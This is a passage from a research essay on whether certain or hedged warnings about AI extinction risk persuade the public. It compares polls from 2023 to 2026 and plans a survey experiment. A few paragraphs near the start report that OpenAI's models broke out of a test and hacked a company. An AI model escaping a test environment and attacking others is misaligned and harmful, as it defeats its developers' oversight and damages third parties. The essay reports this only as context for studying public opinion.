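Take three listeners who start at a 10% chance that advanced AI is dangerous. The figures in the middle columns are invented.

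| What the listener hears | Chance of hearing it if AI is dangerous | Chance if it is not | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An executive's warning, heard by someone who suspects marketing | 60% | 50% | 12% |
| The same warning, heard by someone who trusts the executive | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| News that AI models broke out of a test and hacked a company | 50% | 10% | 36% |

The warning hardly changes the suspicious listener's mind, because an executive looking for publicity would issue it anyway. Replacing "could" with "will" does not help if the listener thinks a publicity seeker would say "will" just as readily, and it might hurt if the listener takes exaggeration as a sign of salesmanship. More certain wording adds information only for people who believe the speaker reserves it for when it is justified. The incident is evidence that does not depend on the executive's honesty, though the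 listener still has to believe the account of it.

Both sides of the AI debate seem to face this problem. Engagious also tested an optimistic script against regulation, and participants did not believe many of its claims about longer lives, abundant food and a booming economy. People who doubt unsupported promises like these will probably also doubt unsupported predictions of catastrophe.

An incident in which AI models hack a company shows that AI systems can escape from a test and do things their makers did not want. It does not show that AI would kill everyone. It helps to answer people who say that AI is not capable of harm, is not a threat yet or will stay under control. These people made up at most 35% of those who rejected the 2023 statement. The incident gives people who put climate change first only an indirect reason to reconsider. A skeptic could also find it reassuring that people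 discovered the attack and that civilization carried on.

A speaker can describe the incident and then say either that AI will kill everyone or that it could. Engagious did not compare those endings. Before the incident, a cautious campaigner who wanted to talk about losing control of AI had mostly forecasts and laboratory tests to offer. Now the campaigner can state as fact that OpenAI's models broke out and attacked another company, and keep "could" for what happens next.

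## How much do concern and support for regulation depend on the question's wording?

Pollsters, like campaigners, have to choose between "could" and "will". In September 2026, while Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was still in the news, several pollsters asked Americans about the dangers of AI, and most found a majority alarmed. But their questions differed too much for the results to show a trend.

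### What the polls of autumn 2026 asked

The firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for the news site Politico on September 13–15. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. The top answer is ambiguous because someone can be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity, meaning that it will have the power to, and still think it probably won't.

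Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". This question asks about worry, and it hedges the threat twice, with "could" and "potentially". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but such harm includes disasters far smaller than extinction.

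YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* repeated a 2023 question that asked how concerned people were, if at all, that AI might bring the human race to an end. In late September, the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported at the end of October that 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over such a system if companies built it. Voters can answer this conditional question without thinking that anyone will succeed in building one.

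| Poll | Question in brief | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | How great is the risk that AI could destroy humanity? | Likelihood, mixed with possibility | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | How concerned are you that AI could potentially threaten human survival? | Worry about a possibility | 73% concerned |
| CBS News | Do you worry that AI will act on its own to harm people? | Worry about a lesser harm | Most worried |
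| YouGov | How concerned are you about the possibility that AI will end the human race? | Worry about a possibility | 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned |
| Bryson Gillette | How much control would humans keep over superintelligence? | Likelihood, if somebody builds it | 61% expect little or none |

Headline writers blurred these differences further. Politico asked people how big the risk was, not how they felt about it, but Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported their answers as fear. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) went further. A person who sees a moderate risk may not be frightened by it.

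Two poll results about AI executives can seem to conflict. About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe their warnings, while 26% called the warnings marketing. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Both results can be true because Politico asked about sincerity and Quinnipiac asked about trust.

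### Why "could", "likely" and "concerned" do not form one trend

Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% would agree that AI could destroy humanity but deny that it is likely to. They would probably call themselves concerned, though they may not have thought about it for a month. Four pollsters who each asked about one of these things could get different impressions of the same person, even if that person's views hadn't changed.

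The same thing happens with a whole population. In the 2024 AI Impacts poll, the median American put the chance of catastrophe at 11%. If people call any chance above 10% a "moderate risk" and only a chance above 50% "likely", just over half of such a public will say catastrophe is a moderate risk, and far fewer will say it is likely.

The share of people who call extinction "likely" also depends on the deadline in the question. In an April 2023 poll by YouGov, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to cause human extinction, with no time limit. Later that month, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 Americans the question with time limits, and 9% thought extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50. In mid-2026, Jain reported that 27% of registered voters thought it likely. These figures and Politico's 63% can't be read as a trend, because the questions differed. Some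 of the rise from 27% to 63% may be real, since Coxon resigned between the two 2026 polls, but nobody can tell how much of it came from the news and how much from replacing "likely" with "moderate risk".

Rethink Priorities pointed out that respondents who say they are "concerned" might mean that extinction is probable, that it would be bad, that they feel anxious, or some mixture. Almost everybody thinks extinction would be bad, so nearly everyone would be concerned in that sense. To separate these meanings, Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects. An estimated 72% worried little or not at all. In the same month, about 46% told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race.

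The number of answers people may choose matters too. When Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let people choose up to three causes, and 26% chose a pandemic. The two extra choices are the simpler explanation for the higher figure, though the public may also have become more afraid of disease in the two years between the polls. In the AI Impacts polls, even whether people used a slider or buttons affected their estimates.

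Definitions can have larger effects. In early 2023 Monmouth University described AI to respondents as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Rethink Priorities suggested that Monmouth's description may have made people imagine a hostile machine, though Monmouth also offered fewer answer options and polled a smaller sample. Bryson Gillette's definition of superintelligence, which mentioned strategy and persuasion, could have similarly influenced how much control voters expected to keep.

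### Did concern fall from 67% to 36%?

One claim is that public concern over losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36%. A search up to December 2026 found no poll that shows this, but it found two unrelated polls with those numbers. Futurism reported on a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 67% believed that AI would have consequences beyond our control. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported a survey in which 36% were concerned about the possibility that AI would end the human race.

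The match may be a coincidence. If somebody did build the claim from these two polls, they compared a belief about unspecified consequences with worry about extinction. They also put the polls in the wrong order, because the poll with the 36% figure took place first, in November and December 2024.

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60%. This claim is more plausible, but it isn't a measured trend either. They cited a 2023 survey from a British government department and the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey of June 2025. Because the two surveys asked different questions of different populations, both could find 60% even if opinion in each country had risen or fallen. Trippenbach and colleagues also call the wider evidence mixed, with some polls suggesting a decline in concern about AI's harms.

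YouGov's question is a better guide because its wording barely changed from 2023 to 2024. YouGov asked it of 20,810 adults in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and of another 1,989 that November. The 2024 survey reported by MarketingProfs used almost identical words. In March 2026, YouGov asked instead about "a technology" ending the human race, so that result doesn't belong in the same series.

| Date | What might end the human race | Very or somewhat concerned |
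|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI | 46% |
| November 2023 | AI | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | AI | 36% |
| March 2026 | "A technology" | 41% |
| September 2026 | AI | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

Concern about extinction seems to have fallen between 2023 and 2024, by about 10 points rather than 31. The samples were large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but differences in how the surveys recruited and weighted respondents could explain part of the drop. Concern has since recovered. If liberals, conservatives and everyone else each made up a third of the public, a 2026 average of 36% would mean that only 3% of everyone else was concerned.

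The recovery was one-sided, with concern since 2023 rising from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changing among conservatives (45% to 44%). Pew Research Center found a similar pattern with a milder question, which asks whether people are more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. The share of Democrats who are more concerned rose from 31% in 2021 to 51% in 2025, while the Republican share fell by 9 points after 2023. Because each pollster kept its own wording from year to year, the divergence they both found is better evidence of a trend than a comparison of polls with different questions.

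Polls that find different levels of concern can still show the same trend. Half of Pew's respondents were more concerned than excited in 2025, up from 37% in 2021. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) found that slightly more people were more excited than concerned (36%) than the reverse (33%), but the concerned share had also risen, from 30% a year earlier.

How partisan the issue looks also depends on the question. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, as did 60% of Donald Trump's voters, and the two groups were equally likely to answer "almost certain". Within a week, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". The polls may both be right, because the first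 figures include people who saw only a moderate risk of a specific disaster, extinction, while the second count only "very serious" answers to a question that let people decide which risks to consider.

### A pause in 2023 and a slowdown in 2026

The best-known case of wording affecting policy support dates from April 2023, shortly after an open letter called for a pause on some AI research. YouGov tried three wordings and found 58% to 61% in favor of a pause and 19% to 23% against. Rethink Priorities suspected that the wording encouraged people to agree, so it wrote a more neutral question. The new question described the signers as "some" technology leaders, rather than more than 1,000 as in one of YouGov's versions, and added that other leaders disagreed. Rethink Priorities found 51% in favor and 25% against.

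Neutral wording probably explains only part of the gap. One of YouGov's versions also mentioned the opposition, and 60% were still in favor. The two pollsters recruited and weighted their samples differently, which alone can change results a great deal. When Rethink Priorities asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, 70% were in favor. Monmouth had asked almost the same question in January and found 55% in favor. If results for similar questions a few months apart can differ by 15 points, a gap of 7 to 10 points between differently worded ones is unsurprising. It is safer to conclude that supporters outnumbered opponents in every version.

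By autumn 2026 pollsters were asking about the pace of AI development in many ways. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported on a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC. A Fox News poll from December 2025 had made voters choose between caution and keeping ahead of countries like China.

| Poll | Choice offered | Result |
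|---|---|---|
| Fox News | A careful approach, or rapid advancement | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27% and 8% |
| Bryson Gillette | Whether companies should build superintelligence | 58% opposed |
| Politico | Pause development, since AI is "good enough", or continue for its benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Four options, including stopping and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

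Politico found that 48% supported a pause, while 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. The polls were two weeks apart, but the answer options could explain the gap without any change in opinion. Politico described two sides, so people who wanted AI to slow down had to choose between a pause and full speed. Quinnipiac offered four options, and a middle one was the most popular. CBS News also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

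The difference between 30% and 48% matters for a group that wants a halt, such as MIRI. A two-way question will make its position look close to a majority view, but many of the people who choose a halt in that question may accept a slowdown if politicians offer one as a compromise.

Similarly, conservatives in the Engagious focus groups disliked "more regulation" as a concept because they distrust bureaucracy, but they grudgingly accepted specific measures. Some of the men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Asking about "regulation" in a poll may therefore understate conservative support for the measures a campaign wants, while asking about safety tests may overstate support for a new agency to run them.

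### What an article about AI's risks changes

Comparing polls can't show the effect of a message, because the respondents, dates and questions differ. A survey experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 held the questions constant. In May 2024 its researchers randomly assigned Americans to read a mock news article on the benefits of AI, one on its risks, or only the short definition of AI that all participants saw. Both articles were just over 400 words long and covered the same topics, such as jobs, health care and education. On education, for example, the benefits article promised students personal tutoring, while the risks article warned that they might stop learning to write.

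The researchers measured opinions on scales from 1 to 7. This table gives each article's effect compared with the definition alone.

| Opinion | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have good effects on jobs, health, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for further development | +0.24 | −0.67 |
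| Importance of federal regulation | No significant effect | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No significant effect | +0.31 |

The risks article had two to three times as much effect as the benefits article on the first three opinions. It also slightly reduced people's faith in science to solve problems, by 0.22 points, which campaigners who rely on scientists' warnings might not want. It shifted opinion on regulation less than a third as much as it shifted support for development.

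These effects may be somewhat too large or too small because the researchers removed anyone who spent under 30 seconds on an article. That left 829 and 877 readers in the two article groups, compared with 1,330 people who saw only the definition. If impatient readers hold different views about AI, removing them from only two of the three groups made the groups less comparable.

The experiment varied whether the article was favorable to AI, not how certain it sounded, and the article's risks were everyday ones such as surveillance and errors rather than extinction. The researchers also describe an earlier experiment with one-sentence messages. The negative message warned that AI "will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity", which presents disruption as certain and extinction as only possible. Among people who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who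 read no message. A full article seems to have more effect than a single sentence, whether the sentence uses "will" or "could".

### The ceiling on support for safety measures

In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, and only 9% opposed it. The question even mentioned a cost, since it asked about such standards "even if it slows down AI development". A perfect message could raise that support by at most 14 points, and a realistic one by much less. If *p* is the share who already agree and a message persuades a share *s* of everyone else, then

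gain = *s* × (1 − *p*).

Suppose a message wins over one in ten of the people who don't yet agree.

| Position | Agree now | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Require independent safety standards | 86% | 1.4 |
| Oppose building superintelligence | 58% | 4.2 |
| Pause development | 48% | 5.2 |
| Stop until safety can be evaluated | 30% | 7.0 |

The first figure is probably too high, because the last 14% are likely to be the hardest to persuade. Even if it were right, an experiment with 1,000 people in each group would usually miss the effect, since chance alone often produces a gap of up to 3 points between groups of that size. If a study finds no difference between "will kill everyone" and "could kill everyone" in support for safety standards, the reason may therefore only be that support was already too high to rise much. Campaigners who want to know whether certainty persuades people would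 learn more by asking about a more divisive measure, such as a pause.

Participants in Engagious's focus groups supported six moderate measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which is another reason to think that fear adds little to support for such measures. Under these measures, the government would test AI systems for risks and tighten export controls on chips. Companies would have to report dangerous incidents and build a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis. States could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would have more say over data centers. People who don't worry about catastrophe can still want a kill switch because they worry about hackers or because it seems foolish not to have one.

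Support can grow stronger even when the share of supporters has little room to rise. In Quinnipiac's poll, 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, but only 74% thought it very important. At Harvard, where agreement with the 2023 statement started at 93%, strong agreement rose by 12 points. But a warning that struck people as absurd could reduce support for safety standards, and a campaign that started with 86% support could lose more supporters than it could gain.

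### Support without salience

Wide support doesn't mean that people will vote, march or write letters about AI. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting the country's workers, and most also rated limiting environmental harm and growing the economy as highly important. Because people rated each goal separately, they could call all of them important without choosing between them.

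AI seems a much lower priority when questions make people choose among issues. Jain's poll let voters name two top issues, and 6% named AI. In Seismic's survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents put the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research finding that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions mostly decide the policy. Lawmakers can then ignore an 86% majority with little electoral risk, because few people in it will base their vote on the issue.

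Jain expects opinion to change quickly if the dangers become real, and compares AI to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but not how badly Republicans would suffer once it happened. In the same poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI, which is a hint that exposure affects opinion.

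The 6% figure is from late May and early June 2026, before most people could have heard of the Hugging Face attack or Coxon's resignation, so it may already be too low. If AI now ranks higher among people's worries, the September polls would not show it, because pollsters asked whether people were worried about AI, not what worried them most. A warning that everyone will die has almost no room to raise support for safety standards but a lot of room to raise salience, so a researcher comparing it with a hedged version should ask people to rank AI against rent, health care and war.

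## How would one test certainty alone?

A research team could test certainty alone with six versions of a single paragraph and a control text. The hard parts are keeping everything else the same when the wording changes and recruiting enough people to detect a small effect.

### One paragraph in six versions

Each participant reads one short newspaper item about an invented professor:

> Helen Marsh has taught computer science at a state university for 20 years and has never worked for an AI company. At a public lecture last month, someone asked her about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically everything. "[Warning]," she said. She urged Congress to pause work on superintelligence until independent scientists can test it.

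Only the warning changes.

| Certainty | Without a condition | With a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Will | "To answer the question you just asked, superintelligent AI will kill everyone" | "If it is built with today's methods, superintelligent AI will kill everyone" |
| 10% | "To answer the question you just asked, superintelligent AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone" | "If it is built with today's methods, superintelligent AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone" |
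| Could | "To answer the question you just asked, superintelligent AI could kill everyone" | "If it is built with today's methods, superintelligent AI could kill everyone" |

This is a factorial design, which combines every level of one feature with every level of another. Researchers randomly assign each participant to read one version. They can compare everyone who read "will" with everyone who read "could", because half of each group saw the condition. They can also compare everyone who saw the condition with everyone who did not, so each participant counts in both comparisons.

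The words about answering a question are padding added to match the seven-word condition, so that the conditional warnings aren't also longer than the others.

In the control text, Marsh answers that superintelligent AI "is a subject that many computer scientists now study", then makes the same request to Congress. Some researchers give their control group nothing to read, but participants here need to read about Marsh before they can say whether they trust her. Including her request also separates the effect of the warning from the effect of hearing a professor ask for a pause.

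The comparison still has a weakness, because "a 10% chance" differs from "will" both in giving a number and in describing a much smaller danger. If the 10% version did worse, researchers couldn't tell whether people dislike numbers or find 10% reassuring. Adding a version with a 99% chance would separate these explanations, but it would require two more groups.

### What else a reader infers from "will"

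People who learn one detail of a scenario often change their beliefs about other details. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) gives the example of describing an imaginary country as a democracy, which also changes where respondents think it is. People who read "will kill everyone" may decide that Marsh is an activist, or that superintelligence is only a year away. If they then support a pause, the reason may be the imagined deadline rather than the warning's certainty.

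Researchers can reduce this problem by stating important details in every version, which is why the item mentions that Marsh has never worked for an AI company. Dafoe and colleagues found that this works for the stated details and closely related ones, but not for the rest. Asking people to consider the scenario in the abstract did not help. Dafoe and colleagues also recommend placebo questions about things the wording should not affect. Researchers could ask respondents how they think Marsh votes and when they expect superintelligence to arrive. If the "will" and "could" groups give different answers, the wording changed something besides the certainty of the warning.

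A campaigner may not mind if "will" makes the danger seem closer as well as more certain. If it does so in a survey, it probably does so on a billboard too, and the campaigner wants to know the total effect. Separating the two effects matters more to somebody who wants to know the effect of certainty alone.

### Checking that readers noticed

Readers in the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues apparently overlooked words like "estimated", and they might overlook "could" just as easily. In *No Harm in Checking*, Kane and Barabas (2018) recommend asking a factual question about the text immediately after measuring the main outcome, so that the question can't influence that outcome. They found no sign that the short delay made people worse at answering it. Participants would pick out what Marsh said from a list of similar sentences, say whether she named a condition, and rate how sure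 she sounded from 0 to 100. If most of them can't tell "will" from "could", a finding of no effect is better evidence of inattention than of certainty making no difference.

Dropping the people who answer wrongly can bias a randomized experiment, according to *On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks*. "Will kill everyone" is probably easier to remember than "could kill everyone". Dropping everyone who forgot would then remove more careless readers from the "could" group than from the "will" group, and the groups would no longer match. Dropping them also has little benefit, since Lundmark (2025), in *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding*, found that it did not change the experiments' main conclusions, although effects were stronger among people who passed such checks, especially checks on the message itself.

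### Choosing the outcomes

Researchers should ask separately whether people believe the claim, whether they trust Marsh, and how worried they are. They should also ask people to estimate the probability that somebody will build superintelligence with today's methods, and the probability that it would kill everyone if they did. A single question could hide the condition's effect. Hoes and Gilardi found a similar problem with their first question, about what AI was "capable of causing", which might mix up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be. They asked about the two separately in their later studies.

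To measure policy support, researchers should ask about a pause rather than safety standards, which 86% of people already favor. The scale also matters. Ashkinaze and colleagues switched to sliders from 0 to 100 in their satellite experiment to keep answers from bunching at the top. Mentioning a cost may also help keep people from agreeing automatically. In its surveys on bias in AI, the FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, reminded people that some of the policies might raise their taxes. Its methods are in a supplement to *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026).

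Finally, participants should get a chance to act. They could sign a real petition for a pause or donate a dollar of their payment to a group campaigning for one.

Three levels of certainty form three pairs, so comparing each pair on five outcomes takes 15 tests. If wording had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. Researchers therefore preregister their plans, which means publishing them before collecting data. For this experiment, the team would name one main comparison ("will" against "could") and one main outcome (support for a pause), and state how it will correct the remaining tests. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

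Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and their results show why correcting for multiple tests matters. In their second study, headlines about extinction seemed to lower the perceived impact of AI's immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, with an uncorrected p-value that rounded to zero. The corrected value was 0.051, and their third study found no such effect. Without the correction and the third study, they might have concluded that extinction warnings distract people from AI's immediate harms.

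### How many people it takes

Two numbers go into the standard calculation besides the size of the effect. The significance level is the risk of a false alarm, usually 5%. Power is the chance of detecting an effect that really exists, usually 80%. For a difference of *d* standard deviations between two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. A difference of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,570 people per group. For a yes-or-no outcome that rises from a share *p* to a share *q*, the formula is

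*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)².

Detecting a rise in support from 60% to 64% takes about 2,300 people per group. In the factorial design, each level of certainty has two versions, and the 2,300 people can be split between them. Three levels and a control group therefore require 9,200 people. Correcting for the three comparisons between levels raises the total by about a third, to roughly 12,300.

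Inattention can further raise the number of respondents needed. YouGov's *Attention check placement and formatting* cites earlier research in which about 30% of online respondents were judged too inattentive for most academic purposes. If those people don't respond to the wording, a difference of 0.1 among the rest shrinks to 0.07 overall, and the number needed rises from 1,570 to 3,200. Surveying the same people a week or two beforehand can offset this. If their earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier answers cuts the required sample by about half.

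Finding out whether the condition changes the effect of certainty is harder still. Researchers would need about four times as many people per version to detect a difference of the same size, so most budgets would allow only a rough answer.

A test with 300 people per group, about as many as *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports for Roniger's experiment, is likely to detect a difference between groups only if it is at least 0.23 standard deviations. The same calculation gives the smallest difference that other published tests were likely to detect, assuming equal groups where sizes were not reported.

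| Test | People per group | Difference it had an 80% chance of detecting |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, third study | 1,200 | 0.11 |
| *Science Communication* experiment, the two articles | 829 and 877 | 0.14 |
| Hou and colleagues, main experiment | 359 | 0.21 |
| Social Change Lab | 315 | 0.22 |
| Roniger | 300 | 0.23 |
| FrameWorks Institute, third survey | 225 | 0.26 |
| AI Impacts, main round | 45 | 0.59 |
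| Wilson | 25 | 0.79 |

Past studies give some idea of how large an effect of wording to expect. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, such as whether to tell a story or use humor. The typical choice changed persuasiveness by about 0.2 standard deviations. The top two tests in the table could easily have detected an effect that size, and the next few had a fair chance, but none of them varied certainty.

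Language intensity, or how strongly a message is worded, may be the closest of the 30 choices to certainty. Its average effect was only about 0.04 standard deviations, which would hardly matter to a campaigner and would take about 12,000 people per group to detect.

Small studies can also mislead when they find an effect. With 300 people per group, a difference has to reach 0.16 standard deviations to count as significant. If the true effect is 0.1, the study will miss it more than three times out of four, and any significant result in the right direction will exaggerate it by at least 60%. Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment on science funding had over 330 people per group, still too few to detect an effect of that size reliably. People who wrote about delayed medical care in their own lives supported the funding 0.10 standard deviations more than people who wrote about something unrelated,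 but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### A second survey

Three weeks later, the researchers would ask the same people the same questions, and also ask what Marsh said. If people who read "could kill everyone" remember her saying that it will, they have forgotten the hedge. It would be just as interesting if people forgot the condition, because they would then remember a conditional warning as a categorical one.

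Some participants won't come back for the second survey. If 30% drop out, a team that wants 1,570 people per group at the end has to start with about 2,240 per group. It should also check whether more people left one group than another, since readers upset by "will kill everyone" might avoid a second survey.

The delay raises an ethical problem as well. Marsh does not exist, and participants have a right to know that. Telling them straight away would spoil the second survey, but waiting would leave thousands of people believing for three weeks that a professor had said AI will kill them. An ethics board might allow a three-week delay only for the milder versions.

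### Why one text per version is not enough

So far the design has only one newspaper item. If "will" does better than "could", the reason might be something about Marsh, or how the word fits that sentence. Wells and Windschitl argue in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that relying on a single text limits how widely a result applies and can also leave researchers unsure what they measured.

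The problem is worse when each group reads a different writer. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts each read one of four passages: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy about other technologies, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that did not mention existential risk. Differences in their reactions could come from the argument, the style or the author's reputation.

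A better plan is to write eight items with different speakers, settings and arguments, and to produce each in all six versions, for a total of 48 texts. Each participant reads one text, chosen at random. Researchers then compare "will" with "could" within each item, where the speaker and argument stay the same. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* criticizes psychologists for usually choosing their texts unsystematically and leaving no record of how, so researchers should write down in advance their rules for composing the items.

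The gain in precision can be large. Suppose the effect of certainty varies from one item to another with a standard deviation of *t*. With *n* people at each level of certainty and *k* items, the standard error of the average effect is

√(2/*n* + *t*²/*k*).

The planned sample has about 3,080 people at each level. If *t* is 0.1, the margin of error is about 0.20 standard deviations with one item and 0.09 with eight. Recruiting a million people to read a single item would hardly reduce the 0.20. The spread that O'Keefe and Hoeken found suggests that 0.1 is not a pessimistic assumption. For 28 of their 30 choices, the range of results to expect in a new study included both positive and negative effects.

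Researchers disagree about how many texts are enough. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, thinks five to ten can be plenty to check that an effect occurs for the supposed reason. Estimating the average effect over all the warnings a campaigner might write takes more texts. With *t* at 0.1, eight texts would give the planned sample only a 63% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.1, before correcting for several comparisons. Sixteen texts would bring that chance back to 80%.

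Simonsohn also wants researchers to report the result for every text. He reanalyzed an experiment with 20 pairs of stories about whether it is acceptable to reveal somebody's secret misdeed. On average, people found revealing it more acceptable when the misdeed was intentional, but nearly half of the pairs showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, and respondents may have wanted to get him help rather than punish him. If "will" beat "could" only in items where the speaker had quit an AI company, that would suggest that something other than certainty caused the difference. A single reversal would be weak evidence, though, because even if certainty had the same true effect of 0.1 in all eight items, there would be about an even chance that at least one showed the opposite effect.

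A person, not a language model, should make the changes from "will" to "could" in the 48 texts and leave every other word alone. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of one newspaper, which was reasonable because they wanted to vary the subject and keep the style constant. Using a model is riskier when the texts are meant to vary in certainty. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read a hedged and an assertive text about artificial sweeteners, either in the original or after AI systems had repeatedly passed them along. Readers found the AI-processed versions more credible, by 0.5 to 1 point on a 7-point scale, and the hedged text seems to have become more assertive as it was passed along.

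### The FrameWorks sequence

Before paying for 12,000 respondents, a team would want to know that people understand the texts. The FrameWorks Institute combined large surveys with several cheaper methods, and a team could use each of those methods here.

| Stage | What FrameWorks did | How it could help test certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Showed messages to 100 people one at a time, in two rounds | Find out whether people hear "could" as "probably won't" |
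| Pilot survey | Tested five definitions of AI on 250 people | Check that "will" sounds surer than "could" |
| Group sessions | Watched six groups of six people discuss the messages | See whether the condition survives when people repeat the warning |
| Experimental surveys | Compared messages with no message in three waves, 7,867 people in all | Run the main test |

The supplement describes this as a sequence in which each stage refined the messages for the next. Its dates don't quite match that description, since the last survey wave ended in March 2023 and the group sessions took place that August. Researchers who copy the method should hold the group sessions before the main survey, while they can still change the messages.

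The early stages can reveal problems that a large survey would miss. In interviews and focus groups, FrameWorks found that people who feared AI might take over seemed reassured when they read that it has no consciousness. The main brief of *Framing the Social Implications of AI* treats this as a success, because FrameWorks wanted people to think about bias instead. In a test of extinction warnings, a harmless-looking phrase like this in a definition could weaken every version.

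The surveys are a less suitable model. With about 225 people per group, they could detect only fairly large effects. FrameWorks also compared each message only with the control group, not with the other messages. Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm rose by 1.75%, which was not significant, when AI was described as an "echo" of society's biases, and by a significant 6.5% when the description also mentioned powerful people. That does not establish that the second version worked better than the first. A test of certainty has to compare "will" with "could" directly.

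### Which results would favor which wording

The team should say before it starts how it will interpret each result.

| Result | What it favors |
|---|---|
| "Will" produces more support for a pause and more signatures than "could", and people trust the speaker as much | Certain wording |
| "Could" or "10%" produces at least as much support, and people trust the speaker more | Hedged wording |
| "Will" does better only when the condition is present | Certain wording with a condition |
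| People noticed the wording, and the data rule out a difference of 0.1 standard deviations either way | Neither |
| The average difference is near zero, but the margin of error is 0.2 or most people missed the wording | Nothing, because the test was too weak |

The last two rows are easy to confuse because a newspaper could report either as "wording makes no difference". With eight items and a margin of 0.09, the team could rule out a difference of 0.1 only if the result was very close to zero.

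The most likely awkward result is that "will" increases support for a pause but lowers trust in the speaker, a trade-off like the one in Roniger's fear article. A campaigner facing a legislative vote next month might accept that, but an organization that wants officials to keep asking for its advice might not.

If "will" and "could" do equally well, comparing them with the control group shows whether either works. O'Keefe and Hoeken stress that two messages can differ little in effect because both are highly persuasive. If both beat the control text by a wide margin, speakers could use whichever wording matches what they believe without being less persuasive.

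## Do test results predict what a campaign achieves?

Suppose a survey experiment finds that "will kill everyone" raises support for a pause by 4 percentage points more than "could kill everyone". A campaign that switched to "will" would probably gain less than 4 points of public support, because most people would never see its message, those who saw it might forget it, and opponents would answer it. Many of the people it persuaded would also do nothing. Researchers have studied each of these problems, mostly in election campaigns.

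### People have to see the message

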